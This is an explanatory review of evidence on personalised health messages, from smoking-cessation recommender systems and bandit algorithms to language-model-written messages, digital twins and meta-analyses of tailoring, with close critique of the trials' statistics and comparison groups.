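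Collaborative filtering also doesn't take into account what a message says. It could recommend advice on smoking in pregnancy to a man if men with similar ratings had liked it. This is a strong reason to use hybrids in health. *A recommender system to quit smoking with mobile motivational messages* (Hors-Fraile, Malwade and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned Taiwanese system that first discards messages that don't fit the user's profile, and only then takes into account how useful other people found the rest. With this filter, a bad prediction may still send a male smoker a dull message, but it shouldn't send him one meant for a pregnant woman.

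### Ratings did as well as ratings plus everything else

To decide what to ask about each message, PERSPeCT's designers had 100 current or former smokers judge five random messages each for influence, emotional response, relevance and preference. The different questions yielded much the same information, so the designers kept only the one about influence, which had predicted outcomes well in an earlier trial. PERSPeCT first learned from the ratings that question produced.

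The designers then compared the nearest-neighbour method, ordinary and Bayesian matrix factorisation, and "collective" versions of both kinds of factorisation, which can analyse ratings together with other data. They kept some smokers out of the training data, gave each algorithm five, ten or 16 of these people's ratings, and measured how well it predicted four others. Bayesian matrix factorisation had the lowest prediction error. Its advantage was statistically significant but small, which suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the differences in mathematical sophistication might lead one to expect.

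The team had labelled the messages by theory and subject, and had records of how often 900 smokers in an earlier trial returned to a quitting website after each email. But a model trained on the ratings alone predicted as well as one that also used these data, so the designers used only the ratings. This is encouraging for a health service, which may be able to choose messages using opinions that people give knowingly, without tracking what they do on its website.

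The test was too limited to show that clicks don't help in general. The website visits came from different smokers and showed only who came back after an email, a cruder signal than a full click-stream. Everyone in the test had also supplied at least five ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether a profile or a record of clicks would help during the cold start, when a system needs them most.

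### The experiment with 120 smokers

In the experiment, PERSPeCT chose the messages for 74 smokers and a rule-based system chose them for the other 46. The rule-based system picked at random among messages written for the smoker's current readiness to quit (Faro, Orvek and colleagues, 2019, *Dissemination and Effectiveness of the Peer Marketing and Messaging*). An earlier trial with 900 smokers had found that its messages increased quitting compared with a website that sent none, so it was a strong baseline. PERSPeCT had to stay within the same readiness groups, so the experiment tested only whether it could pick better than chance inside them.

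The smokers received an email every day for 30 days and rated how far it influenced them to quit. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each day and counted the days on which the average reached 4 ("agree"). PERSPeCT's group reached it on more days (P = .02). The abstract reports 73 per cent of days (23 out of 30) against 44 per cent (14 out of 30), but 23 out of 30 is 77 per cent and 14 out of 30 is 47 per cent. The error makes little difference to the comparison, because counts of 22 and 13, which would fit the printed percentages better, also give a P value of about .02.

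More importantly, these are percentages of days, not of smokers. Faro and colleagues wrote in the 2019 protocol that 74 per cent of smokers who received the recommender's messages had agreed that the messages influenced them, compared with 45 per cent of the others. The experiment did not show this, because a group's average rating can pass 4 on most days even if a large minority of the group never agrees.

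Counting days also makes the difference look larger and more certain than it was. The same smokers produced every day's average, so the 30 days are not 30 independent observations. A small gap can also look large if the two averages fall on either side of the cut-off of 4. During the first 12 days, the groups' average ratings were 4.10 and 3.86. Later they were 4.05 and 3.98, a gap that chance could easily explain (P = .12). Among the 49 less educated smokers, the recommender's group reached 4 on 23 days and the comparison group on only seven. This contrast is striking, but it comes from a small subgroup and the same way of counting.

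The gap shrank as PERSPeCT collected more data on each smoker, although one would hope for it to grow. This may be because PERSPeCT sent the library's most popular messages first and then had only weaker ones left. If so, much of its early advantage may have come from sending messages that smokers generally preferred, rather than from matching messages to individuals. The experiment could have tested this with a third group that received the most popular messages in order, the same for everyone at a given stage, but it had no such group.

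The results for behaviour were inconclusive. Of those who completed the follow-up, 36 per cent of PERSPeCT's group (20 of 55) and 32 per cent of the comparison group (11 of 34) had stopped smoking for at least a day (P = .70). With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 24 percentage points to a harm of about 16. Sadasivam and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their discussion that PERSPeCT had shown a greater influence on quitting, but added that the differences were not significant. Their call for a larger trial was better supported.

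### A larger trial finds no benefit

The larger trial, Smoker-to-Smoker, followed smokers for six months instead of one. Faro, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 741 smokers to the recommender and 746 to the standard rule-based messages (*Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention*, 2023). The main outcome was whether people said at the end of the six months that they had not taken even one puff in the past seven days.

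Of the 801 who answered, 35.4 per cent of the recommender group had quit, compared with 40.1 per cent of the standard group. After adjustment for sex and education, the odds of quitting were 0.81 times as high with the recommender (95 per cent confidence interval 0.61 to 1.08). The result favoured the standard messages, but the trial found no clear difference. Nearly half the participants were missing, but counting all of them as smokers gives a similar result, with 19.7 per cent of the recommender group and 20.9 per cent of the standard group having quit. On that assumption, the data are hard to reconcile with a benefit from the recommender of more than about three percentage points.

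Faro and colleagues suggest that the standard messages were hard to improve on because they already worked, and that ratings from about 900 people were few compared with what large companies collect. Both points are reasonable. More ratings would probably improve the predictions, but it is less clear that better predictions would help more people quit.

The trial's positive headline result concerned tools for recruiting friends and relatives, not the recommender. Of the participants who received these tools, 44.8 per cent quit, compared with 30.8 per cent of those who didn't. But the researchers gave the tools to everyone who had joined through a friend, and those people quit unusually often. Among participants assigned at random, 34.6 per cent of those with the tools quit and 30.8 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gap should therefore not be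 credited to either the tools or the recommender.

### What happens when people don't rate

Participants rated a smaller share of their messages in *Smoker-to-Smoker*, where they earned nothing for rating, than in the smaller PERSPeCT experiment, where they could earn up to 100 dollars in gift cards, partly for rating messages. In PERSPeCT, 78 per cent rated all 30 messages. Chen, Houston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, analysed 731 of the *Smoker-to-Smoker* participants who had the recommender. On average, each received 59 messages and rated 13. Thirty-eight per cent never rated one.

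The system could learn nothing from these people. Worse, if a smoker didn't rate a message, the system sent the same one again next time. Taken literally, this rule would send someone who never rated messages the same one for six months. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was a poor choice, particularly if people hadn't responded because they disliked the message. The rule is also a plausible reason for the trial's disappointing result. The trial tested the recommender as its users experienced it, and many of them received very little personalisation.

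Those who did respond were often too polite to give informative ratings. Thirty-seven per cent of them said that every message they rated was influential. If Ana gives everything a 5, her ratings don't vary, so their correlation with Ben's can't be calculated. Chen and colleagues propose a scale from 1 to 10, which might spread the answers out.

The researchers also checked whether the system recovered after a bad choice. Among 246 smokers who had given a low rating and then rated the next message, 58 per cent gave a higher score at least four times out of five. This could have happened even if the system had learned nothing from the low ratings, because most people rated most messages highly, so any message that followed a rare low score was likely to score higher.

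Chen and colleagues found that people who rated more messages were more likely to quit. After six months, 12.5 per cent of those who never rated a message had quit, compared with 27 per cent of those who rated more than 60 per cent of theirs. They caution that an observational study cannot establish cause. The result is also doubtful because the study counted everyone who failed to answer the final survey as a smoker, and 71 per cent of the non-raters failed to answer, compared with about 5 per cent of the frequent raters. Among those who answered, the order reverses, with about 43 per cent of non-raters and about 28 per cent of frequent raters having quit. That comparison is biased as well, since people who had quit may have been more willing to reply. The link between rating and quitting therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the people who didn't answer.

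The same study found slightly higher ratings from African American users than from others, an average of 4.3 compared with 4.1. Faro, Nagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation*, had earlier compared 55 African American smokers who used PERSPeCT with 64 white smokers from the previous experiment, and Chen and colleagues regard the findings as compatible. The recommender may suit African American smokers particularly well, or some groups may give more generous ratings. A comparison in which everyone has a recommender does not show which explanation is right.

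### Apps in Taiwan and Seville

A separate group of researchers put similar ideas into phone apps. Hors-Fraile, Candel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Collective Intelligence in Health Recommender Systems for Smoking Cessation*, compared two ways of choosing messages for people in Taiwan who had downloaded an app to help them quit smoking. For 181 of them, the app picked at random from the messages that fitted their profile. For the other 190, it applied the same filter and then chose messages that similar users had rated highly. It judged similarity by profile rather than past ratings, so it could find similar users for someone who had not yet rated any messages.

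The researchers expected the hybrid system to do better, but on most measures it didn't. The two groups liked their messages about equally and rated about the same number, but people with the simpler system used the app on more days and reported their smoking status more often. The abstract is inconsistent about quitting, describing the two groups' abstinence results as similar in one sentence and the simpler system's as better in the next. The hybrid did lead to more attempts to quit among people who had completed their profiles, which makes sense if it needed that information, but this was one of many subgroups. The trial also had only 371 people, instead of the 1,000 the researchers had planned to recruit online.

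The most impressive figures come from *A Mobile Health Solution Complementing Psychopharmacology-Supported Smoking Cessation* (2020), which reports on 240 smokers at a hospital clinic in Seville. All of them received medication and behavioural therapy, and half also received the app with the recommender. After a year, the abstinence rate was 2.15 times as high in the app group as in the other group, counting everyone who had enrolled. The clinic checked for smoking with breath and urine tests, which makes the outcome more trustworthy than the self-reports in the other trials.

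This is good evidence that adding the app helped, but weak evidence for the recommender inside it. The app also had breathing exercises, small games to distract people from cravings, and counters for money saved and days without smoking. Patients without the app got none of these features and no messages. A version that sent the same messages in random order might have worked as well.

Details of the Seville trial even count slightly against the recommender. It tried to learn when each patient was most likely to open a message, but the delay between sending and opening did not get shorter. Patients liked its messages more over time, but the system predicted the tastes of those who quit about as well as the tastes of those who didn't. The researchers expected messages sent at random to earn one-third likes, one-third dislikes and one-third neutral answers, and they judged the system's predictions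 against that baseline. But if a library is well written, patients may like most of its messages whoever receives them, so the proper baseline is the share of likes that random messages from the same library would earn.

Adapt2Quit, the trial whose recruiters watched people rate their first five messages, is newer than Smoker-to-Smoker and has a stronger measure of quitting. Kamberi and colleagues enrolled 757 low-income American smokers, sent the messages by text instead of email, and planned to confirm abstinence with a carbon monoxide test. They finished the six-month follow-up in November 2024, but the protocol contains no results on quitting. Even a clear success would not show that a recommender chooses messages better than a simple rule, because the comparison group receives no motivational messages. Both groups are asked every two weeks whether they want a referral to a quitline,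 so the trial can show whether recommended messages add something to that offer.

### Liking a message and acting on it

A recommender that predicts ratings perfectly can still pick the less useful message. Suppose 20 in every 100 smokers would quit this year anyway. A message congratulating them on thinking about their health gets a 5 from almost everybody but doesn't change how many quit. A message telling them to ring a quitline today annoys many of them and averages 3.5, but three more people in every 100 quit because of it. A recommender trained on ratings will send the congratulations.

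PERSPeCT's developers had a reason to use ratings of influence, since earlier research had linked these ratings to later quitting. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Of the smokers whose average rating was above 4.5, 32.5 per cent quit, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who averaged 3 or less. But this is a difference between people, and a recommender has to choose between messages for the same person. A determined smoker may rate everything highly and also be more likely to quit, so the pattern doesn't show that sending a reluctant smoker messages she rates a little higher would make her more likely to quit.

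Messages that people rate highly could still help indirectly, by keeping people interested enough to continue opening them. Sadasivam and colleagues make this argument about the early days of a programme, when most people are still paying attention. It is plausible, but the Taiwanese trial doesn't support it, because people using the hybrid system were active on fewer days than people using the simpler one.

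The distinction between liking a message and acting on it matters as much for adverts as for emails. Gaysynsky and colleagues, in their review of newer methods in health communication, discuss work by Kim and colleagues on using a recommender to choose anti-smoking adverts. Even if a recommender always predicted correctly which advert a smoker would prefer, researchers would still need a trial to find out what she did after watching it.

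Training a recommender on quitting itself would target the right outcome, but there is little data to train it on. The 731 smokers whom Chen and colleagues studied supplied roughly 9,500 ratings and only 146 reports of having quit. A rating applied to one message and could influence the next choice within days, whereas a report of quitting came after six months and dozens of messages and couldn't show which of them, if any, had helped.

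## How do newer systems learn from replies or write each message afresh?

Quitting comes too late to guide the choice of the next message, but other outcomes can be measured sooner. A phone can count the steps someone takes on the day she gets a text about walking, and a person can report his mood the same evening. A system can use these responses to adjust what it sends the next day.

### Trying messages and learning from the results

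A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns from people's responses which message to send in each context. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines has to spend money on each to find out which pays best. In health messaging, the algorithm reads the context, such as the time of day and how far the person walked yesterday, and chooses a message. It then records a reward, a number measuring the response, and updates its estimate of how well that message works in that context.

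The hard part is choosing which message to send. Always sending the one with the best record so far would lead to the same popularity bias as in a recommender, but trying every message equally often would mean continuing to send some that are probably useless. Thompson sampling is a common compromise that makes the choice partly random, giving each message a chance of being sent equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the best one.

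Suppose message A has helped 8 times in 10 and message B 2 times in 3. Before the first trial, the algorithm treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the trials, the plausible rates for A follow a curve called Beta(9, 3), where the first number is the successes plus one and the second is the failures plus one. B's curve is Beta(3, 2). The averages are 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 for A and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 for B, but B's curve is much wider because it is based on only three trials.

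The algorithm draws one random number from each curve and sends the message with the higher number. If it draws 0.70 for A and 0.81 for B, it sends B, even though A has the higher average. If B helps, its curve becomes Beta(4, 2), with an average of 0.67. If B fails, its curve becomes Beta(3, 3), with an average of 0.50. A's curve stays the same because A wasn't sent.

With the original curves, B wins the draw about 27 per cent of the time. One success would raise that to about 37 per cent, and one failure would lower it to about 14 per cent. As results come in, the curves narrow and the weaker message wins less often, so nobody has to decide when to stop experimenting.

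The example leaves out context. A simple way to add it is to keep separate curves for different situations, such as mornings and evenings, but each curve then gets fewer trials. Most systems instead use a formula that predicts the reward from facts about the person and the moment, and draw the formula's weights at random in the same way.

### Text messages about walking and mood

HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, was an early use of such methods in health. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports on the first eight people to use a version that learned from their steps. In the half-hour after each time the app could send a prompt, they took on average 125 more steps than in a first week without suggestions, and seven of the eight improved. The study had no comparison group, so the increase could be due to the learning or to the effect of having a new app.

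Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, had two comparison groups. Their trial, DIAMANTE, followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Each morning a bandit using Thompson sampling chose a type of feedback on the person's steps, a type of motivational message and a time of day, aiming for as many steps as possible that day. A second group received messages picked at random from the same library, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19 per cent in the bandit's group, far more than in the others. Adding the estimated gains to the estimated starting levels gives a less impressive picture:

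| Group | Daily steps at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The bandit group increased its walking the most, but it also started lowest, and by the end all three groups were walking about the same distance. The differences at the start were small enough to be due to chance, so some of the bandit group's gain may be a return to normal after an unusually low start.

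The bandit's group also got more messages. Both systems could send nothing, but the bandit skipped the motivational message only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the random system. It is therefore unclear whether the bandit's advantage came from choosing messages better or from sending more of them. The analysis allowed people's starting levels to differ but not their trends, which makes a difference between trends look more certain than it is. Among the 105 people recruited online, the three groups' trends did not differ significantly. DIAMANTE is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for bandits than the 19 per cent figure suggests.

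A larger trial found no clear benefit. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) tested StayWell, which texts people a daily mental health tip and then asks them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Over 60 days, the algorithm chose whether to send a tip, which of six types to send and at which of three times of day, using the mood rating as its reward. Depression scores fell by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with the mood question alone, differences that chance could easily explain (P = .23). The result for anxiety was closer to statistical significance (P = .053). The group that received no tips answered the most mood questions.

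The algorithm probably never learned enough for this to be a fair test. It built a separate model for each user, so it had at most 60 mood ratings to judge about 20 combinations of tip and time. The published counts suggest that its choices were still close to random. Both the algorithm and the random system sent each type of tip about eight times per person on average, and neither sent anyone the same type more than 18 times. If the algorithm had discovered what suited each person, it would have sent some people one type far more often than that. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest learning from all participants together, which would need less data from each. They also suspect that rating one's mood every day is itself a treatment, in which case the comparison group was treated too.

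### What a language model knows about its reader

In these trials, people had written every message beforehand. A language model can write a new one, but its training included nothing about John. The system has to put its information about him into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. The prompt might include that John is 38, has smoked for 15 years and fears gaining weight, with an instruction to write two sentences encouraging him to try again. This doesn't change the model, so if the next prompt leaves out the profile, the next message will be general enough for any smoker.

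Some of the details may come from a questionnaire that John filled in that morning. Others may come from stored memory, such as the notes ChatGPT keeps between conversations, which a program adds to the prompt when the user returns. If the records are too long to include in full, the program can search them and add only the passages that seem relevant, which is called retrieval. The search usually turns each text into a vector and picks the texts whose vectors are closest to that of the current question. The program can also search other people's records for users with similar profiles and show the model what they wanted to know. This is related to collaborative filtering, but the model receives similar users' words and profiles, whereas the older method used their ratings.

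A system can also divide the work among several prompts. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, had older adults describe a health habit they wanted and what stood in their way. The researchers used one prompt to have a model identify what kind of support the person needed, a second to have it pick a strategy from a list of 36 or devise a better one, and a third to have it write a story in which an invented older person used that strategy. The 31 participants found these stories more relatable and relevant than two fixed ones. But both fixed stories were about eating, so a reader who wanted to walk more would probably have preferred any story about walking. All the stories were shown as posts by older people in online communities, and the researchers did not disclose that a model had written them.

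### Five methods over 28 days

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared bandits with language models directly. Every day for 28 days, participants answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence, wrote a few lines about their day and received one message about exercise. Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the costs of inactivity or comparing them with others. The software randomly picked one of five methods for producing the message each day, so participants could compare all five. They rated each message's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

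| What chose the technique | What supplied the wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

Messages written by a language model scored about a point higher than templates. The bandit algorithm produced no detectable gain with either type of message, and showing the language model past messages made no clear difference.

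A companion paper on the same study helps to explain why the bandit achieved so little. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, give the formula with which it predicted the reward for technique a:

μₐ = X · β + γₐ.

X holds the person's answers that day, β holds the weight of each answer, and γₐ is the effect of the technique. X · β is the same for all four techniques, so it can't affect which one comes out highest. If the software followed this formula, the bandit was searching for the technique that worked best on average, and a confident student and a discouraged one had the same chance of receiving each technique. Matching techniques to people would have required extra terms, such as a separate effect of comparison on people who feel confident. The result is therefore poor evidence against bandits that use context to choose.

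The templates were also at a disadvantage because participants had just written about their day and a template could not respond to any of it. One complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." People would not have this complaint about a service that never asked them to write, so the one-point gap probably overstates what a language model would add to an ordinary text-messaging programme. The gap does suggest that a service that invites people to write should respond to what they wrote.

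When not told which technique to use, the language models stressed the benefits of exercise in 60 to 70 per cent of their messages. This may have been reasonable, since participants rated such messages highest, at 3.74 compared with 2.93 for messages about the costs of inactivity. Part of that gap arose because the language models wrote so many of the messages about benefits, and people preferred their wording. Adjusting for how the messages were produced reduces the gap from 0.81 to 0.53. Relying on one technique also means the system rarely collects evidence about who would do better with another. Several of the people interviewed liked the variety, and one said that participants would stick to a single type if they could choose. Hofer and colleagues suggest telling the model to try something new every tenth message or so.

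The study was small. Ninety-three people enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment, 28 finished the final questionnaire and nine gave interviews. Most were connected with a university, and their average age was under 22. They judged the messages' helpfulness themselves, immediately after reading them. Song and colleagues found only small and uncertain changes in motivation over the month. Because participants received a mixture of all five methods, the study could not have shown which method caused even a large change.

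### Predicting what a smoker will think of a message

Language models can also predict ratings, as a recommender does. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages about quitting on their content and on how much they would help with cravings and with quitting. The researchers gave a language model a smoker's profile and seven of these messages with their ratings, then asked it to predict the ratings of the other three. They called the result a "digital twin", although it is just a prompt containing one person's profile and earlier ratings.

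The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The figure was at most 38 per cent for two conventional machine-learning methods and 39 per cent for language models without the smoker's past ratings. When the researchers merged the five points into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

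The language model's contribution to this improvement is harder to judge. The conventional methods used only facts about the smoker, such as age and cigarettes per day. They received neither the message nor the seven past ratings, so they predicted the same rating for every message a given person read. A fairer comparison would have been with matrix factorisation, or even a rule that predicts each smoker's most common past rating, but Han and colleagues report neither. They also tried many combinations of model and prompt and highlighted the best, which slightly inflates the top scores. However, the models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

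Unlike collaborative filtering, the twins can judge a message nobody has rated, so a health service could use them to screen a hundred drafts before showing any to a smoker. In the study, people gave higher ratings to the messages the twins scored highest than to messages picked at random. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a good rating may not mean the message changes what anyone does.

### Summaries that answer the reader's questions

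Ratings may not even show whether people understood what they read. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked people without medical training to read summaries of medical research. Each of the 50 who finished read three summaries written by experts. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. Their average score on a comprehension test was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities surveyed, from simplicity to how well the text suited them, but the people who gave the highest ratings understood no more than the rest.

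Comprehension did improve, but personalisation may not be the reason. Before the test, readers in the personalised condition had already discussed the research with a chatbot, which could have taught them the answers regardless of the summary. They also always read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped. A third group, who asked questions and then read a standard summary, would have shown how much the tailored text added.

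In a separate test of personalisation's drawbacks, Chan and colleagues had five language models write summaries with and without a reader's profile, then checked the explanations that the models added against passages from medical papers. With GPT-5.2, adding the profile as a list of facts raised the share of readers' questions that the summary covered from 43 to 56 per cent. The share of added explanations that the passages supported fell from 64 to 51 per cent, and it fell for the other four models too. An unsupported explanation isn't necessarily false, because the check used only five passages and another model did the judging.

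The format of the profile also mattered. When it was a first-person life story, one small model, Qwen3-4B, produced biased statements about a social group in 6.5 per cent of its summaries. It produced none when the profile was a list, and the two GPT models produced none with either format. In one case, retrieving examples from two similar readers also made another small model, Mistral-7B, less accurate. The share of its simplified statements that matched the original research dropped from 94 to 58 per cent. Extra information about people can evidently make a weaker model explain the medical facts less accurately.

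### Letting people build their own

The reader can also do some of the design. "Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary words and letting a language model write it. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) used it to help people walk more, eat better and spend less time on screens. They randomly assigned 300 people to five groups of 60. One group got a standard tracking app. In the other four, a model wrote an app for each person based on their goal and preferred features. In two of those four groups, the model also received answers about what motivated the person, and in two of the four, people could ask for up to three revisions. One of the apps showed a record sleeve that filled in as its user cut hours of screen time.

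None of the generated apps beat the standard one on any outcome the researchers had specified in advance, including satisfaction and intention to change. The study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so a modest benefit remains possible. Among people who could not revise their generated app, those whose app drew on their motives felt more strongly that it was their own (an average of 3.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 for the others). The gap was smaller among people who could revise theirs (3.16 compared with 2.80). These were exploratory results from among many comparisons, so they need repeating.

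The chance to revise had no detectable effect, and people who revised most were the least satisfied, though they may have revised because their first app was poor. The revision tool was also clumsy because each request made the model rewrite the whole app without seeing the current version or any earlier request, so asking for a bigger button could undo the previous change. People who had both personalisation and revision typically spent 32 minutes on the study, compared with eight for those with the standard app. The study took place in one sitting, and nobody measured whether participants later walked more or used their phones less.

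### Nobody reads the message first

StayWell's developers wrote 250 tips, reviewed them and kept 192. An expert can read a library of that size in an afternoon and remove anything dangerous. Nobody can review messages in advance when they are written only after a user asks for them, so designers depend on instructions to the model and automatic checks of its output. Ahmed and colleagues prohibited weight-related content, comparisons with other people and any numerical target the user had not set. Their software then rejected apps for faults such as banned words, and 21 of the 240 first versions needed a repair. They make clear that this did not replace clinical review. A list of banned words can catch "failure", but not a politely worded suggestion that is wrong for someone with a heart condition.

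Such lists can be crude. StayWell's software scanned users' replies for words such as "kill" and "die" so that staff could step in if someone was in danger. Of its 20 alerts, 19 were false, including some triggered by "skills" or "San Diego". The one genuine alert led staff to contact a participant who had written about wanting to die, so the list was worth having. But it would have missed anyone who expressed the same thought without using the listed words.

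The newer systems also encourage people to reveal more. A bandit can work with step counts and the time of day, whereas a language model writes a better reply if the person explains what is wrong. Participants in Hofer and colleagues' study wrote about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and some said they told the system things they would not have told friends, because it was not a person. What people write becomes part of the prompt, which usually goes to the company that runs the model. Ahmed and colleagues arranged for their provider to keep no copies, but users of an ordinary chatbot can't count on that.

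Finally, it is harder to find out why a person received a particular message when a language model wrote it. With Thompson sampling, an auditor can look up the curves for A and B and see that B had a 27 per cent chance of being sent. A language model has no such record. Hofer and colleagues told theirs to explain each choice of technique, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. Even the model's inputs can be uncertain. Song and colleagues say that the version with a history received the person's last ten interactions, including ratings, while the prompt that Hofer and colleagues printed for the same study mentions up to five past messages. Ahmed and colleagues stored every prompt in full, so an investigator could at least check what text their model had received.

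## Do personalised messages change what people believe or do?

To find out whether a message helped John, researchers have to compare people like him who received it with people who received something else, because even a complete record of why he received it would not show whether it helped. The answer depends heavily on what the other people received.

Suppose that in a trial, 8 of every 100 smokers quit with no messages, 10 with messages written for somebody else, 12 with good general advice and 13 with messages personalised to them. Personalised messages then help five more smokers in every 100 to quit than no messages do, and one more than general advice does. They help three more than messages written for somebody else, but two of those three only reflect how much worse those messages worked than general advice.

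A health service that sends no messages can learn something from a trial that compares personalised messages with none. A service that already sends good general advice and is deciding whether to collect personal data needs a trial that compares personalised messages with that advice. A comparison with misdirected messages can test whether readers respond to the fit between a message and themselves, but personalised messages could easily do better than misdirected ones and still be no more effective than a leaflet.

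### Emails for 900 smokers

The rule-based messages that PERSPeCT tried to improve on had done well in an earlier trial, reported in *Evaluating the QUIT-PRIMO clinical practice ePortal to increase smoker engagement* (Houston, Sadasivam and colleagues, 2015). Its 900 participants were American smokers whose doctors had referred them to a quitting website. The researchers randomly assigned 299 to the website alone, 164 to the website plus motivational emails matched to their readiness to quit, and 437 to the website, the emails, a counsellor they could write to and a link to an online support group.

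Six months later, 17 per cent of respondents in the website-only group had not smoked for a week, compared with 25.7 per cent in the email group. The odds of quitting (the number who quit divided by the number who didn't) were 0.20 without emails (25/122) and 0.35 with them (82/237). The published odds ratio is 1.70 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 2.81), although the share who quit was only about 1.5 times as high with emails. Nearly half the participants never answered. If they all kept smoking, the shares who quit were 8.4 per cent without emails and 13.6 per cent with them.

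This is reasonable evidence that the emails helped, but we can learn little from it about tailoring. The website-only group got no emails, so the two groups differed in how often anyone reminded them about smoking. Houston and colleagues report four emails in the first week and two a week after that, though Sadasivam and colleagues later described a schedule about half as dense. Two reminders a week might help a smoker regardless of their content. Both groups also had some tailoring, because the website was tailored to readiness to quit. Nearly three-quarters of the people who got emails could also write to a counsellor, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since they quit no more often than people with emails alone. To measure what tailoring the emails added, the trial would have needed a group that got just as many emails from the same library, picked without regard to readiness.

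### A Norwegian attempt to isolate tailoring

In *Effect of Tailoring in an Internet-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Wangberg, Nilsen and colleagues (2011) tried to separate the effect of tailoring from that of a website's other features. They randomly assigned 2,072 smokers to one of two versions of a Norwegian website. Both had a discussion forum, a diary and tests of nicotine addiction. One version also sent up to 150 messages over a year, based on each smoker's quit date and answers to a questionnaire. For example, someone whose friends all smoked got a warning 58 days after quitting that some of them might like to see him fail.

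| Time after joining | Quit with tailored messages | Quit without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| 3 months | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| 12 months | 11.2% | 11.7% |

These figures count everyone who didn't reply as a smoker. The early advantage is clear, but it had gone by the end of the year, perhaps because the messages became much less frequent after three months. The last row is the least certain, because only 847 people had reached one year when the researchers stopped collecting data, and fewer than a third of them replied. The data are still consistent with a lasting benefit of up to about four percentage points.

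Despite its title, the trial has the same weakness as the American one. The comparison group received notices and reminders to fill in questionnaires, but no advice by email, so the trial compared up to 150 messages with none. Some of the messages were also barely tailored. For example, one said that nicotine has left the body five days after the last cigarette, which applies to anyone who stopped five days ago.

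Wangberg and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with fairer comparisons. Strecher and colleagues gave one group of smokers a tailored online programme and another an untailored one. Among people who had logged in at least once, 22.8 per cent of the tailored group and 18.1 per cent of the untailored group had stayed off cigarettes after 12 weeks. Etter gave the comparison group a report that looked tailored but assumed the same answers from everybody, such as low confidence about quitting. Twelve per cent of each group tried to quit within 48 hours. Etter's design is close to ideal, but two days is very little time, and the assumed answers were true of some smokers.

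### Small gains across many trials

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which makes small effects easier to detect. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), the best-known early meta-analysis of tailoring, combined 57 studies of tailored print with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing one's behaviour was 0.074. If half of all participants had changed, that would correspond to about 54 per cent of those who received tailored material changing, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. The effect varied with the behaviour, the number of contacts and what the comparison group received, so the average combines results from different kinds of comparison.

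Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored programmes with 106,243 participants. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, a review that summarises their work, reports that 56 per cent of women had regular mammograms with tailored messages, compared with 50 per cent with untailored ones. That is one more woman screened regularly for every 17 who get the tailored version. Results did not differ significantly between messages delivered in print, on a computer or by automated phone call.

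More recent meta-analyses usually report a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups divided by how much individuals vary. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) pooled 18 studies of people with long-term conditions or at risk of them. The difference was 0.29 when tailored messages were compared with no information, and 0.16 when they were compared with general health information. This means the average person who got tailored messages was more active than about 61 per cent of people who got nothing and about 56 per cent of people who got general information. If tailoring had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

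So nearly half of the apparent benefit of tailoring disappears when the comparison group has something to read. The two estimates come from different sets of trials, so the exact fraction means little, and only half the studies had a low to moderate risk of bias. Still, 0.16 is close to the effect Noar and colleagues found for printed leaflets sixteen years earlier, about 0.15 on the same scale. The newer programmes had better technology, but these results show no sign that tailoring had become much more effective.

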